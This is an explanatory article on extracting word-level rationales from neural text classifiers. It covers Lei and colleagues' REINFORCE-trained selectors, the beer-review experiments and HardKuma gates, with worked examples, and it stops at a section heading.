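# Rationale extraction with stochastic gates: finding the words a text classifier relies on

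## What an extracted rationale is

An extracted rationale is a subset of the words in a text that serves as the explanation of a classifier's prediction about that text. If a classifier labels a product review "negative", the rationale might be the five or six words that express a complaint about the product. Most later work follows the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), in which one neural network picks the words and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers still disagree about whether the picked words should count as the reason for the prediction.

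The survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) defines text classification as assigning labels to texts, which may be sentences, search queries, paragraphs or whole documents. A neural text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or, in many recent models, pieces of words. It replaces each token with a word vector, a list of numbers representing it. The network's layers then combine these vectors into what *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls higher-level representations. By that stage, the vector at each position usually carries information about the neighbouring words as well. The last layer turns the result into a probability for every label. A person cannot tell from all these numbers why the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.93.

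Such a classifier can be explained as a whole or one prediction at a time. A global explanation covers its behaviour on every text. For example, Thrun (1995) extracted if-then rules from trained networks, and Craven and Shavlik (1996) extracted decision trees. A local explanation covers a single prediction and may not apply to others. Rationales are local, since a word like "flat" may determine the prediction for a beer review but have no effect on the prediction for a television review.

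### One review and its mask

Take a beer review of twenty tokens, counting each punctuation mark as one:

> A lovely amber colour, but the **taste is flat and stale**. I poured half of it away.

Suppose that a classifier labels the review negative and that the words in bold are the rationale. A gate is a number attached to a token: 1 keeps the token and 0 removes it. The mask is the full list of gates in the order of the text, here

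0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Five of the twenty gates are open, so the selection rate is 25%. (Some methods also allow values between 0 and 1, and then every token with a gate above zero counts as selected.) Published selection rates are often lower. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used averaged 145 words, and their models kept about 7% of the words, or roughly ten in a typical review, to explain a rating for smell. Their example of a good rationale for a five-star rating of a beer's look is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

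Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and sufficient, and they prefer words that form phrases to words scattered over the text. They assume, without testing it, that a short selection is easy to interpret.

Sufficiency is the degree to which the rationale alone yields the prediction made from the full text. If the classifier sees only "taste is flat and stale" and still outputs "negative" with about the same probability, the rationale is sufficient. Comprehensiveness is the degree to which the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed. In this example, the remaining text still contains "I poured half of it away", and a competent classifier could well label the review negative based on that sentence, in which case the rationale would be sufficient but not comprehensive. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, observe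 that the words people mark are also often enough to support the label without being all the evidence for it. For some of their datasets, they had to collect a second, exhaustive set of markings.

The literature uses "sufficient" in two senses. For Lei and colleagues, a rationale is sufficient if it leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, require that a *correct* prediction be possible from the rationale alone. The difference matters when the classifier is wrong. If it had wrongly labelled the beer review positive, "lovely amber colour" might be sufficient in the first sense but could not be in the second. The first sense seems better for judging explanations, because an explanation of a mistake should show what led to it.

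### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many earlier papers treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers usually measure it for rationales by comparing them with the words people would pick. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used.

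The beer review shows that a highlight can convince a reader without identifying the words the classifier relied on. Suppose that training reviews containing "but" mostly had low ratings, and that the classifier learned very little besides this pattern. It labels the review negative because of "but". A separate program, trained to imitate human highlighting, marks "taste is flat and stale". Any reader will find this a good reason for a negative label, but the classifier didn't rely on it. Changing "flat and stale" to "crisp and fresh" would leave the label negative, while changing "but" to "and" would make it positive. A reader couldn't predict either result from the highlight alone.

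A rationale that is plausible but unfaithful may do more harm than none at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

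They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" because an explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and say for which tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Before 2016

Text classification first used rationales as training data. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used them to get more out of an annotator's time. One of the three highlighted phrases in 1,800 labeled film reviews that would encourage someone to see or avoid the film, about 8.5 per review. For each phrase, the team made a contrast copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, here a linear classifier with one learned weight per word, with the added condition that the original should score higher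 for the right label than each copy by a set margin, and a penalty for falling short. On 200 held-out reviews, accuracy at the largest training size rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

These rationales record why a person chose a label, so they don't explain any model's prediction, but DeYoung and colleagues later based their comprehensiveness measure on the study's contrast copy. The study also gives some idea of how consistently people choose rationales. Four annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. Most phrases overlapped with one that another annotator had marked, but in four cases a passage marked as support for a positive verdict overlapped with one that someone else had marked as support for a negative verdict. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws". Agreement with human rationales is therefore a somewhat imprecise standard, even for plausibility.

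Titov and McDonald (2008), in *A Joint Model of Text and Aspect Ratings for Sentiment Summarization*, came closer to a model that selects words itself. They had 10,000 hotel reviews in which guests had rated service, location and rooms, and they wanted to collect the passages about each aspect. Their model assigns every word to a topic and links topics to aspects, so that words in the "rooms" topic help predict the rating for rooms. The assignments come from Gibbs sampling, which redraws the topic of one word at a time given the current topics of all the others.

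Bastings and colleagues describe Titov and McDonald's method as joint training of a classifier and a model that predicts a "stochastic mask", a random choice of the words that count. This description fits the simplest version, in which words outside an aspect's topic are not used to predict its rating. Titov and McDonald did not use that version because ratings for different aspects tend to be correlated (all three were the same in 5,250 of the reviews), and a remark about the hotel in general predicts all of them. The most predictive words for "rooms" are therefore often not about rooms. The model they used computes one score from all the phrases in the review and a second, aspect-specific score from the phrases in the topic, so it finds relevant words without withholding the others.

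In neural networks, attention weights are another candidate for an explanation. An attention layer computes a weight for every token and passes on the weighted average of the vectors at all positions, so the tokens with the largest weights could be read as the rationale. In the beer review, these might be "flat" and "stale". But Wu (2022) points out in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* that the softmax, the usual function for producing the weights, never yields an exact 0 or 1. A token with a weight of 0.01 still contributes to the average, whereas a closed gate removes it. Earlier layers have also usually mixed the vectors before attention averages them, so the vector at "stale" may already carry information about "but". DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing is the likely cause of several negative findings about whether attention weights are faithful explanations.

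LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a trained classifier without changing it, so its explanations are post-hoc. For the beer review, it would delete various subsets of the tokens, run the classifier on each resulting copy, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the tokens still present. The linear model's weights rank the tokens. The model only has to hold for texts close to this review, which is why the explanation is called "local". For the classifier that depends on "but", LIME would probably give "but" the largest weight, which would be correct, though few human readers would choose that word. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes work on post-hoc methods as often aiming at mathematical measures of faithfulness, and work on rationale extraction as aiming at explanations that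 people can interpret. LIME's linear model only approximates the classifier, which still uses all twenty tokens, so a low weight is an estimate that a word matters little, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Select, then predict

A select-then-predict model chooses words as part of making its prediction. The selector takes the text and outputs a gate for every word. The predictor, which has its own parameters, computes the label from the words whose gates are open. Lei and colleagues call these two parts the generator and the encoder. Unlike Zaidan's classifier, the model doesn't need highlighted phrases to learn from. Lei and colleagues train both parts together on texts and their ratings, sampling the gates at random, and penalize every word kept and every switch between kept and removed words.

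In Bastings and colleagues' version, the model multiplies each word vector by its gate before passing it to the predictor. A gate of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a gate of 0 turns it into zeros. With the mask above, "lovely" becomes a vector of zeros, as would "hideous" in the same place, so the predictor receives the same input and gives the same output for both. Words with a zero gate should therefore not affect the predictor's output. Attention weights and LIME don't guarantee this. Because of this guarantee, DeYoung and colleagues credit models that pass only extracted snippets to the classifier with faithful explanations "by construction".

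Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified with the same tests as post-hoc explanations. The guarantee that removed words cannot affect the label holds only while the mask stays fixed. The selector that produces the mask takes the whole text as input, including the words it removes. Replacing "lovely" with "hideous" may therefore change which words it keeps, and the label may change with them. A removed word can still affect the label indirectly, through the choice of the other words.

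How much the selector's access to the full text matters depends on how the selector uses it. Suppose that, like the earlier classifier, it relies on the word "but". It keeps "taste is flat and stale" when the text contains "but", and "lovely amber colour" when it does not. The predictor uses only the kept words, but the selector has already chosen between negative and positive because of a word that does not appear in the rationale. *This Reads Like That* (2023) reports that Jacovi and Goldberg described this type of failure in 2021: the selector in effect makes the decision itself, then extracts words that strongly indicate the class it chose.

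*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) treats the selector's own process as still needing explanation. In what the paper calls an honest model, the selector picks words without bias towards a label and leaves the prediction to the predictor. The two-part design allows this, but it doesn't prevent the selector from picking words that favour a label.

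## 2016: choosing words by random sampling

Lei and colleagues gave their selector no examples of good rationales, so they had to judge its selections by the predictor's performance. If the predictor got close to the rating from a handful of words, those words were probably worth keeping. Their method draws a selection at random, measures how well the predictor does with it, and adjusts the selector to make better selections more probable. The adjustment is the difficult part because each word is either selected or not, and ordinary gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly.

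### Two selectors and a predictor

The selector is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. One pass runs forwards through the text and another runs backwards, so the two hidden states at a word carry information about what comes before and after it. From these states the selector computes a score for the word at position t, the logit aₜ, and the sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability:

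pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aₜ))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a larger logit gives a larger probability. The program then samples the gate zₜ, which is 1 with probability pₜ and 0 otherwise.

The independent selector draws each gate independently, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities of its gates. This means it can't choose one of two words at random and always drop the other. Suppose either "flat" or "stale" is enough to predict a low rating, and the selector keeps each with probability 0.5. It will then keep both words a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time. The recurrent selector adds a hidden state that records the gates drawn so far, so the probability of keeping "stale" can fall to 0.1 if the mask already includes "flat" and rise to 0.9 if it doesn't. Keeping one word can also make the selector more likely to keep the next,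 which helps with phrases.

The predictor is another recurrent network. It processes the kept words in order and computes a rating from its last hidden state. Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 3.5 stars became 0.7.

### The cost of a mask

Every mask z has a cost, with one term for the prediction error and two for the form of the rationale:

C(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected)

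The numbers λ₁ and λ₂, fixed before training, set the penalties for each selected word and each switch, respectively. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ at 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004, with λ₂ always twice as large. These penalties are tiny, but so are the squared errors. Their best predictor, given the full text, had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to an error of roughly half a star.

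If λ₁ is 0.0003, the rationale "taste is flat and stale", with five words and two switches, has a penalty of 0.0015 + 0.0012 = 0.0027. Dropping "is" and "and" leaves three words but six switches, which raises the penalty to 0.0009 + 0.0036 = 0.0045. The longer selection therefore has the lower penalty, even if the two extra words contribute nothing to the prediction. So a word's presence in such a rationale isn't good evidence that the predictor needed it, because the word may have been selected only to join two words that the predictor did need.

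The error term also does not quite match Lei and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, which is that the selected words should give nearly the same prediction as the full text. The term compares the prediction from the selected words with the reviewer's actual rating, and joint training never requires a prediction from the full text. Training therefore rewards rationales that allow a *correct* prediction, as Bastings and colleagues require.

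Since the selector draws its masks at random, training minimises the expected cost, the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities:

E[C] = Σ p(z) · C(z)

The sum covers every possible mask, and a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. The twenty-token beer review has 1,048,576, and an average review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³. Each mask would need its own run of the predictor, so Lei and colleagues estimate the average from a few sampled masks.

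Averaging the loss over masks also penalizes a selector that sometimes keeps the wrong words more than its average prediction would suggest. This is easiest to see in the probabilistic version that Bastings and colleagues give for classification, where the error term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the true label. Suppose the selector draws two masks equally often, and the predictor assigns the true label a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The average probability is 0.5, which corresponds to an error of 0.69, but training averages the errors for the two masks, which gives 1.20. By Jensen's inequality, the average error can never be lower than the error of the average probability. The two are equal when the label has the same probability under every mask the selector is likely to draw.

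### Deriving the gradient

Gradient descent uses the change in the loss when a parameter of the selector changes slightly, but a single sampled mask gives no useful information about that change. Raising the probability of "lovely" from 0.500 to 0.501 almost never changes the gate that the program draws, and when it does, the gate jumps from 0 to 1. So the derivative through the gate is zero except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

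The expected cost, however, changes smoothly because the probabilities do. Let θ be any parameter of the selector. Every sum in the derivation runs over all masks.

1. ∂E[C]/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ C(z) · p(z). This is the definition of the expected cost.
2. = Σ C(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ. For a given mask, the cost depends on the predictor and the text but not on θ, so only the probability has a derivative.
3. = Σ C(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ · p(z)/p(z). The last factor equals 1.
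4. = Σ p(z) · C(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, so ∂p(z)/∂θ divided by p(z) is ∂log p(z)/∂θ.
5. = E[C(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ]. A sum weighted by p(z) is an average over masks drawn from the selector.

The third line brings back the factor p(z), which turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate. The program draws a mask, runs the predictor once to get the loss, and multiplies the loss by the derivative of the mask's log-probability, so it never has to differentiate through a gate. This is the REINFORCE estimate, which Williams introduced in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards or penalties that follow its own random actions.

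For the independent selector, the derivative of the log-probability is very simple. If the gate is 1, its log-probability is log pₜ, and the derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − pₜ. If the gate is 0, its log-probability is log(1 − pₜ), and the derivative is −pₜ. Both cases fit one formula:

∂log p(z)/∂aₜ = zₜ − pₜ

The predictor's parameters affect the cost directly and don't affect the probabilities of the masks, so the program can train the predictor by applying ordinary backpropagation to each sampled mask and averaging the gradients. Lei and colleagues call the whole procedure "doubly stochastic" because it samples both the training texts and the masks.

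### Two words, four masks

In an invented two-word example, the text is "lovely amber" and the true rating is 1. The selector keeps each word independently with probability 0.5, so all four masks are equally likely. The predictor outputs 0.9 if the mask includes "lovely" and 0.5 if it doesn't, regardless of "amber". The penalty is λ₁ = 0.05 per selected word, and switches carry no penalty (λ₂ = 0).

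| Words kept | Prediction | Cost | Gradient sample for "lovely" | Same, after subtracting 0.18 from the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.035 |
| "lovely" | 0.9 | 0.06 | +0.030 | −0.060 |
| "amber" | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.150 | −0.060 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.11 | +0.055 | −0.035 |
| average | | 0.18 | −0.0475 | −0.0475 |

The fourth column is the cost times (z − 0.5), where z is the gate of "lovely". For the mask that keeps only "lovely", the value is 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. The column's average, −0.0475, is the exact gradient. Gradient descent moves the logit against the gradient, so a negative value makes "lovely" more likely to be kept, as it should.

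However, two of the four samples have the wrong sign, including the one from the best mask. If the program draws "lovely" alone and takes a step of size 1, the logit falls by 0.03 and the probability of "lovely" drops from 0.5 to 0.4925. This happens because every cost here is positive, so each update makes the mask that was drawn less likely. A mask with a low cost only loses less probability than one with a high cost, so it takes many draws for the updates to move the probabilities in the right direction overall.

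The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that doesn't depend on the sampled mask, from the cost. With the mean cost of 0.18 as the baseline, masks with below-average cost become more likely and those with above-average cost less likely, and all four samples for "lovely" get the right sign. The average gradient estimate stays the same for any b. The subtraction changes it by b · Σ p(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ, which equals b · Σ ∂p(z)/∂θ. This is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1.

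In this example, the baseline cuts the variance, the average squared distance of a sample from the true gradient, by a factor of about 53. Averaging over sampled masks would also reduce it, but the same improvement would take about 53 masks for every text instead of one. In real training nobody knows the mean cost exactly, so a running average of recent costs often takes its place. Lei and colleagues average the gradient over a few sampled masks and mention variance reduction as a possible addition to their method.

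A baseline doesn't solve the whole problem, as the logit of "amber" shows. Its exact gradient is +0.0125, which lowers the word's probability, since selecting "amber" adds 0.05 to the cost and improves nothing. With the baseline, the four samples in the order of the table are −0.035, +0.060, +0.060 and −0.035, so two still have the wrong sign. When the program draws both words, "lovely" brings the cost below average, and the update raises the probability of "amber" as well. REINFORCE uses the same number, the total cost, to evaluate every gate in the mask. In a review of 145 words, the signal for each word is therefore mixed with the effects of the other 144.

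The gradient for "amber" comes entirely from the length penalty, which can be computed without sampling. With independent gates, the expected number of selected words is the sum of their selection probabilities, and the penalty's gradient for one logit is λ₁ · p · (1 − p), here 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Lei and colleagues still computed the penalty from the sampled mask, arguing that a rationale is easier to assess after the selector has produced it. Bastings and colleagues later used the expected penalty.

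### How unstable the training is

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, measured how much this method's results vary between runs. They rebuilt it with BERT-type networks, already trained on large amounts of text, and ran it with five random seeds per dataset. The seed fixes all the random choices in a run, including the sampled masks. On film-review sentences averaging 17 words, with a fifth of the words kept as one contiguous span, the macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Guessing between the two classes would score about 0.5. The same type of network scored between 0.89 and 0.90 when given the full sentence. Scores varied much less on other datasets, from 0.85 to 0.89 for sorting news articles by topic and from 0.62 to 0.64 for judging answers to questions about a passage.

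The penalties caused a separate problem. For each dataset, Jain and colleagues tried twenty combinations of λ₁ and λ₂, and in many cases the trained model selected the entire document or nothing. They had already softened the length penalty so that it applied only above a target length. A fixed λ₁ sets the penalty per word, but the share of words selected depends on training, so finding a value that leads to, say, 10% of the words takes trial and error. When they wanted a different length, they had to repeat the search.

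These findings don't show how much of the instability comes from REINFORCE. Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of their networks, a different set-up from the small recurrent networks of 2016. They also tested the gates of Bastings and colleagues, which don't use REINFORCE, and one variant's scores on the news articles ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. So some of the difficulty seems to come from training two networks that depend on each other, however the gradient is estimated.

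### Beer reviews and their correlated ratings

Lei and colleagues took their main test from a collection of 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky had gathered for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). Each review has a text and separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and the beer overall. According to Stanford's *Web data* page on the collection, the reviews run from January 1998 to November 2011, and the data is no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request.

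McAuley and colleagues wanted to find out which sentences of a review discuss which aspect, so they needed labelled sentences. They first hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews, but the workers agreed with the first author's labels only about 30% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11. The team then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and their kappa was 0.93. Some knowledge of beer evidently helps, because a labeller has to know that "medium thick body with low carbonation" describes the palate. Lei and colleagues list 994 annotated reviews and used them only for testing.

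Correlations between the ratings caused a problem in training. People who like a beer's smell tend to like everything else about it. The average correlation between two ratings is about 0.64 (1 would mean that they always rise and fall together), and between taste and the overall score it is 0.79. A model can therefore predict the smell rating fairly well from phrases such as "delicious" or "I would never drink this again", which aren't about smell. Titov and McDonald had found the same problem in hotel reviews.

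Lei and colleagues reduced the correlation between aspect ratings by selecting which reviews to train on. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four, then collected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as one that rated a beer's smell highly and everything else poorly. They kept adding reviews until the correlation in the collection rose sharply. This left between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect, out of 1.58 million. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 0.5 even after this selection.

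In these subsets, words about other aspects are poor predictors, so training encourages the selector to keep words about the right one. The experiment thus tests the method under conditions that favour it. In the full collection, "delicious" might well be a good predictor of the smell rating, in which case training would reward the selector for keeping it.

### Precision on the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues report precision, the share of selected words that fall in sentences the annotators had labelled with the target aspect. They compared their two selectors with two baselines. One, an attention model, selects the words with the largest attention weights. The other, a linear support vector machine, selects the single words and word pairs with the largest learned weights. They matched the number of selected words as closely as they could, at 13 or 14% of the text for appearance and 7%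 for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent selector | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

For smell, only one in twenty of the words the recurrent selector keeps is in the wrong sentence. The independent selector's precision is within 1.5 points of the recurrent selector's on every aspect, so coordinating gates mattered less here than the example of "flat" and "stale" might suggest. During training on the smell ratings, the recurrent version learned faster, but both had low precision in the early passes through the data and ended up close together. Lei and colleagues chose the final version by its loss on held-out reviews, without looking at the annotations, so the high precision doesn't come from tuning to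 the annotators' labels.

Bastings and colleagues also reproduced the result with their own implementation of the method, which scored 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5%. Their HardKuma gates reached 98.1, 96.8 and 89.8% at about the same selection rates, so the annotations can't explain why the earlier selectors reached only 80% on palate.

High precision means that most of the selected words are in sentences that two people who know beer marked as being about the right subject. It measures agreement with annotators, and so plausibility. The annotators never saw the model, and they marked what each sentence was about, not which words justify a rating. "Poured" in a sentence about appearance therefore counts as a hit just as much as "ruby". A selector that kept only the comma in each smell sentence would score 100%, even though this would be degeneration, in which the two networks settle on uninformative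 words as signals for the label.

A faithful highlight can also lower precision. A model trained on the full, correlated data might predict the smell rating from "delicious" and highlight that word. The highlight would correctly identify what the predictor used, but it would count as an error because "delicious" is in a sentence about taste. The table therefore shows only that the method is better than attention at finding words on the right topic. The argument that the selected words are more faithful than attention weights has to rest on the method's design, because this experiment doesn't test it.

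In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues trained the recurrent model on 220,000 reviews to predict all the ratings at once, and varied the penalties to change how much text it selected. The model's error came close to that of the best full-text predictor even when it used only a small part of the text. The selected words therefore contain most of the information needed to predict the ratings. This supports their sufficiency, though a model could achieve the same result with words that no annotator would choose.

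### Finding similar questions

The 2016 study's other test had no annotated rationales. It used 167,000 questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Each question has a title and a longer body, and users had marked 16,000 pairs as similar. The predictor turns each question into a vector, and the program ranks candidate questions by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as that of a given question. Training pushes the vectors of similar questions to align more closely than those of randomly chosen ones. The rest of the method is the same, except that λ₁ is between 0.008 and 0.015, far higher than for the beer reviews.

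Lei and colleagues assumed that a better rationale would lead to better retrieval. They gave each query twenty candidate questions and measured mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the truly similar questions rank near the top.

| Text used | Share of words | MAP, development set | MAP, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Full body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
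| Independent selector | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent selector | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent selector | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent selector | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the rationales perform nearly as well as the question titles, which they regard as an upper bound because askers write them as short summaries. This is true on the development set, which they also used to choose between models. On the test set, the best selector scores 4.4 points below the titles and 2.6 points above the full body, and one of the independent selectors scores slightly below the full body.

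Even so, selecting about a tenth of the words works at least as well as using the whole question body, which suggests that the selectors discard mostly irrelevant detail. In several published examples, the recurrent selector picked out parts of error messages, which people seldom put in a title but which help identify another user with the same fault.

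## 2017–2019: random gates that gradient descent can train

Backpropagation can't compute a gradient through a gate that is either 0 or 1, so REINFORCE evaluates every gate in a mask by the same number, the total loss. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers developed random gates whose values change gradually with the selector's output, which lets backpropagation compute a separate gradient for each word. The hard part was making gates that could still be exactly 0, since only an exact 0 removes a word.

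### Where the gradient stops

A random 0-or-1 gate can take the form of a fixed calculation on random noise. The program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and opens the gate if

logit + log(u / (1 − u)) > 0

This opens the gate with probability equal to the sigmoid of the logit. All the randomness is now in u, which doesn't depend on the selector.

Suppose the logit of "lovely" is 0 and the program draws u = 0.3. The sum is −0.85, so the gate is closed, and it stays closed if the logit rises to 0.01. With u fixed, the derivative of the gate is 0, so by the chain rule the gradient for the logit is also 0. A higher logit opens the gate more often because it moves the sum past the threshold for a few more values of u, but the derivative at a fixed u does not measure this effect.

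One remedy, the straight-through estimator, changes only the backward pass. It uses the hard 0 or 1 to compute the prediction, then replaces the gate's zero derivative with that of a smooth function, such as the identity. Wu notes that the resulting gradient is biased, meaning wrong even on average, but that the method often works well in practice. The other remedies change the gate itself.

### Concrete gates

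The Concrete distribution, also known as Gumbel-softmax, replaces the threshold with a slope. Two groups published it in 2016: Maddison, Mnih and Teh, and Jang, Gu and Poole. For a single gate, the formula is

s = sigmoid((logit + log(u / (1 − u))) / τ)

The temperature τ is a fixed positive number. As it approaches 0, the slope steepens until it is almost a threshold, and the gate has the same problem as a 0-or-1 gate. At a higher temperature, a small change in the logit always changes the gate a little. With a logit of 0 and τ = 2/3, noise values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gate values of 0.036, 0.5 and 0.964.

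This reparameterisation makes the gate a differentiable function of the logit and of noise that the selector doesn't control. In the earlier example with the text "lovely amber", the predictor output 0.9 with "lovely" and 0.5 without it, and ignored "amber". Suppose that for gate values between 0 and 1 it outputs 0.5 plus 0.4 times the gate of "lovely". The derivative of the squared error with respect to that gate is then negative, so training opens the gate further. The derivative with respect to the gate of "amber" is zero, whatever the noise. Under REINFORCE, half of the samples for "amber" had the wrong sign because the effect of "lovely" was mixed in. Wu explains that reparameterisation differentiates through the loss, while REINFORCE treats it as a black box, and adds that reparameterised gradients usually have lower variance.

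Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, applied the Gumbel method to a rationale model like Lei and colleagues'. They wanted to train hotel-review classifiers from only 200 labelled reviews per aspect, on which people had highlighted rationales. Their system learned from beer reviews how to turn rationales into attention weights, then converted the highlighted hotel rationales in the same way. Learning this required rationales for tens of thousands of beer reviews, too many to collect by hand, so the rationale model produced them. On hotel location, the final classifier was 84.5% accurate, against 82.1% for the best competing method. Bao and colleagues chose the Gumbel method for "fast and stable convergence", but they didn't report a comparison with REINFORCE.

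A plain Concrete gate never reaches 0. This is a serious drawback for rationales, because removed words are guaranteed not to affect the predictor only if their gates are exactly 0. A gate of 0.036 makes the vector for "lovely" very short, but it still differs from the equally shortened vector for "hideous", and the predictor can learn to tell them apart.

### Stretching and clipping

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this problem for a different purpose, which was to prune neural networks during training by setting unneeded weights to exactly zero. The L0 in the title is the number of nonzero values. Each of their gates belongs to a part of the network and has one learned logit for all inputs, whereas a rationale model computes new gates for every text.

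Their Hard Concrete gate starts with a Concrete sample s, stretches it to an interval slightly wider than 0 to 1, and clips whatever falls outside:

t = l + (r − l) · s

gate = min(1, max(0, t))

Louizos and colleagues set l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and τ = 2/3. The three samples above, 0.036, 0.5 and 0.964, stretch to −0.057, 0.5 and 1.057, and clipping turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1. The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

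P(gate ≠ 0) = sigmoid(logit − τ · log(−l / r))

A Hard Concrete gate with a logit of 0 is open with probability 0.83, while a 0-or-1 gate with the same logit is open half the time. The Hard Concrete gate is open more often because it also counts as open at every value between 0 and 1.

On a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, the method reduced a network with layers of 784, 300 and 100 units to 219, 214 and 100. Its error was 1.4%, against 1.8% for three earlier pruning methods, although those left fewer units in the later layers. Louizos and colleagues point out that the method also works with distributions other than the Concrete, as long as they allow reparameterisation and the probability of falling below 0 or above 1 after stretching can be computed.

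### The HardKuma gate

Bastings and colleagues applied the recipe to words and replaced the Concrete distribution with the Kumaraswamy distribution, which Ponnambalam Kumaraswamy published in a hydrology journal in 1980. It covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two positive shape parameters, a and b. The selector computes both for every word. The density, which gives the relative likelihood of each value k, is

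f(k) = a · b · k^(a−1) · (1 − k^a)^(b−1)

The cumulative distribution function, or cdf, gives the probability of a value no greater than k. *LycheeDecode* (2026), a method for speeding up language models on long inputs that also uses HardKuma, derives it by substituting w = 1 − x^a in the integral of the density. The integrand becomes b · w^(b−1), and the result is

F(k) = 1 − (1 − k^a)^b

Setting F(k) equal to u and solving for k gives the inverse cdf, which turns uniform noise into a Kumaraswamy sample:

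k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

Bastings and colleagues chose the Kumaraswamy distribution because it closely resembles the better-known Beta distribution, whose shapes they found more intuitive. Unlike the Kumaraswamy, the Beta has no simple formula for turning noise into samples. Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, found that drawing Beta samples took nearly ten times as long as drawing Kumaraswamy samples.

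After drawing k, the program stretches and clips it just as Louizos and colleagues did. The result is the HardKuma gate. Take a = b = 0.5, which gives a U-shaped density with most of its mass near the two ends, and stretch it to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1:

| Noise u | Kumaraswamy sample k | Stretched value t | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
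| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The gate is 0 whenever t is 0 or less, which happens when k is at most −l / (r − l), here 0.1 / 1.2 or 0.083. It is 1 whenever k is at least (1 − l) / (r − l), here 1.1 / 1.2 or 0.917. The cdf therefore gives both probabilities directly:

P(gate = 0) = F(−l / (r − l)) = 1 − (1 − 0.083^0.5)^0.5 ≈ 0.157

P(gate = 1) = 1 − F((1 − l) / (r − l)) = (1 − 0.917^0.5)^0.5 ≈ 0.206

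The remaining probability, 0.637, belongs to values strictly between 0 and 1.

### Learning from the samples that aren't clipped

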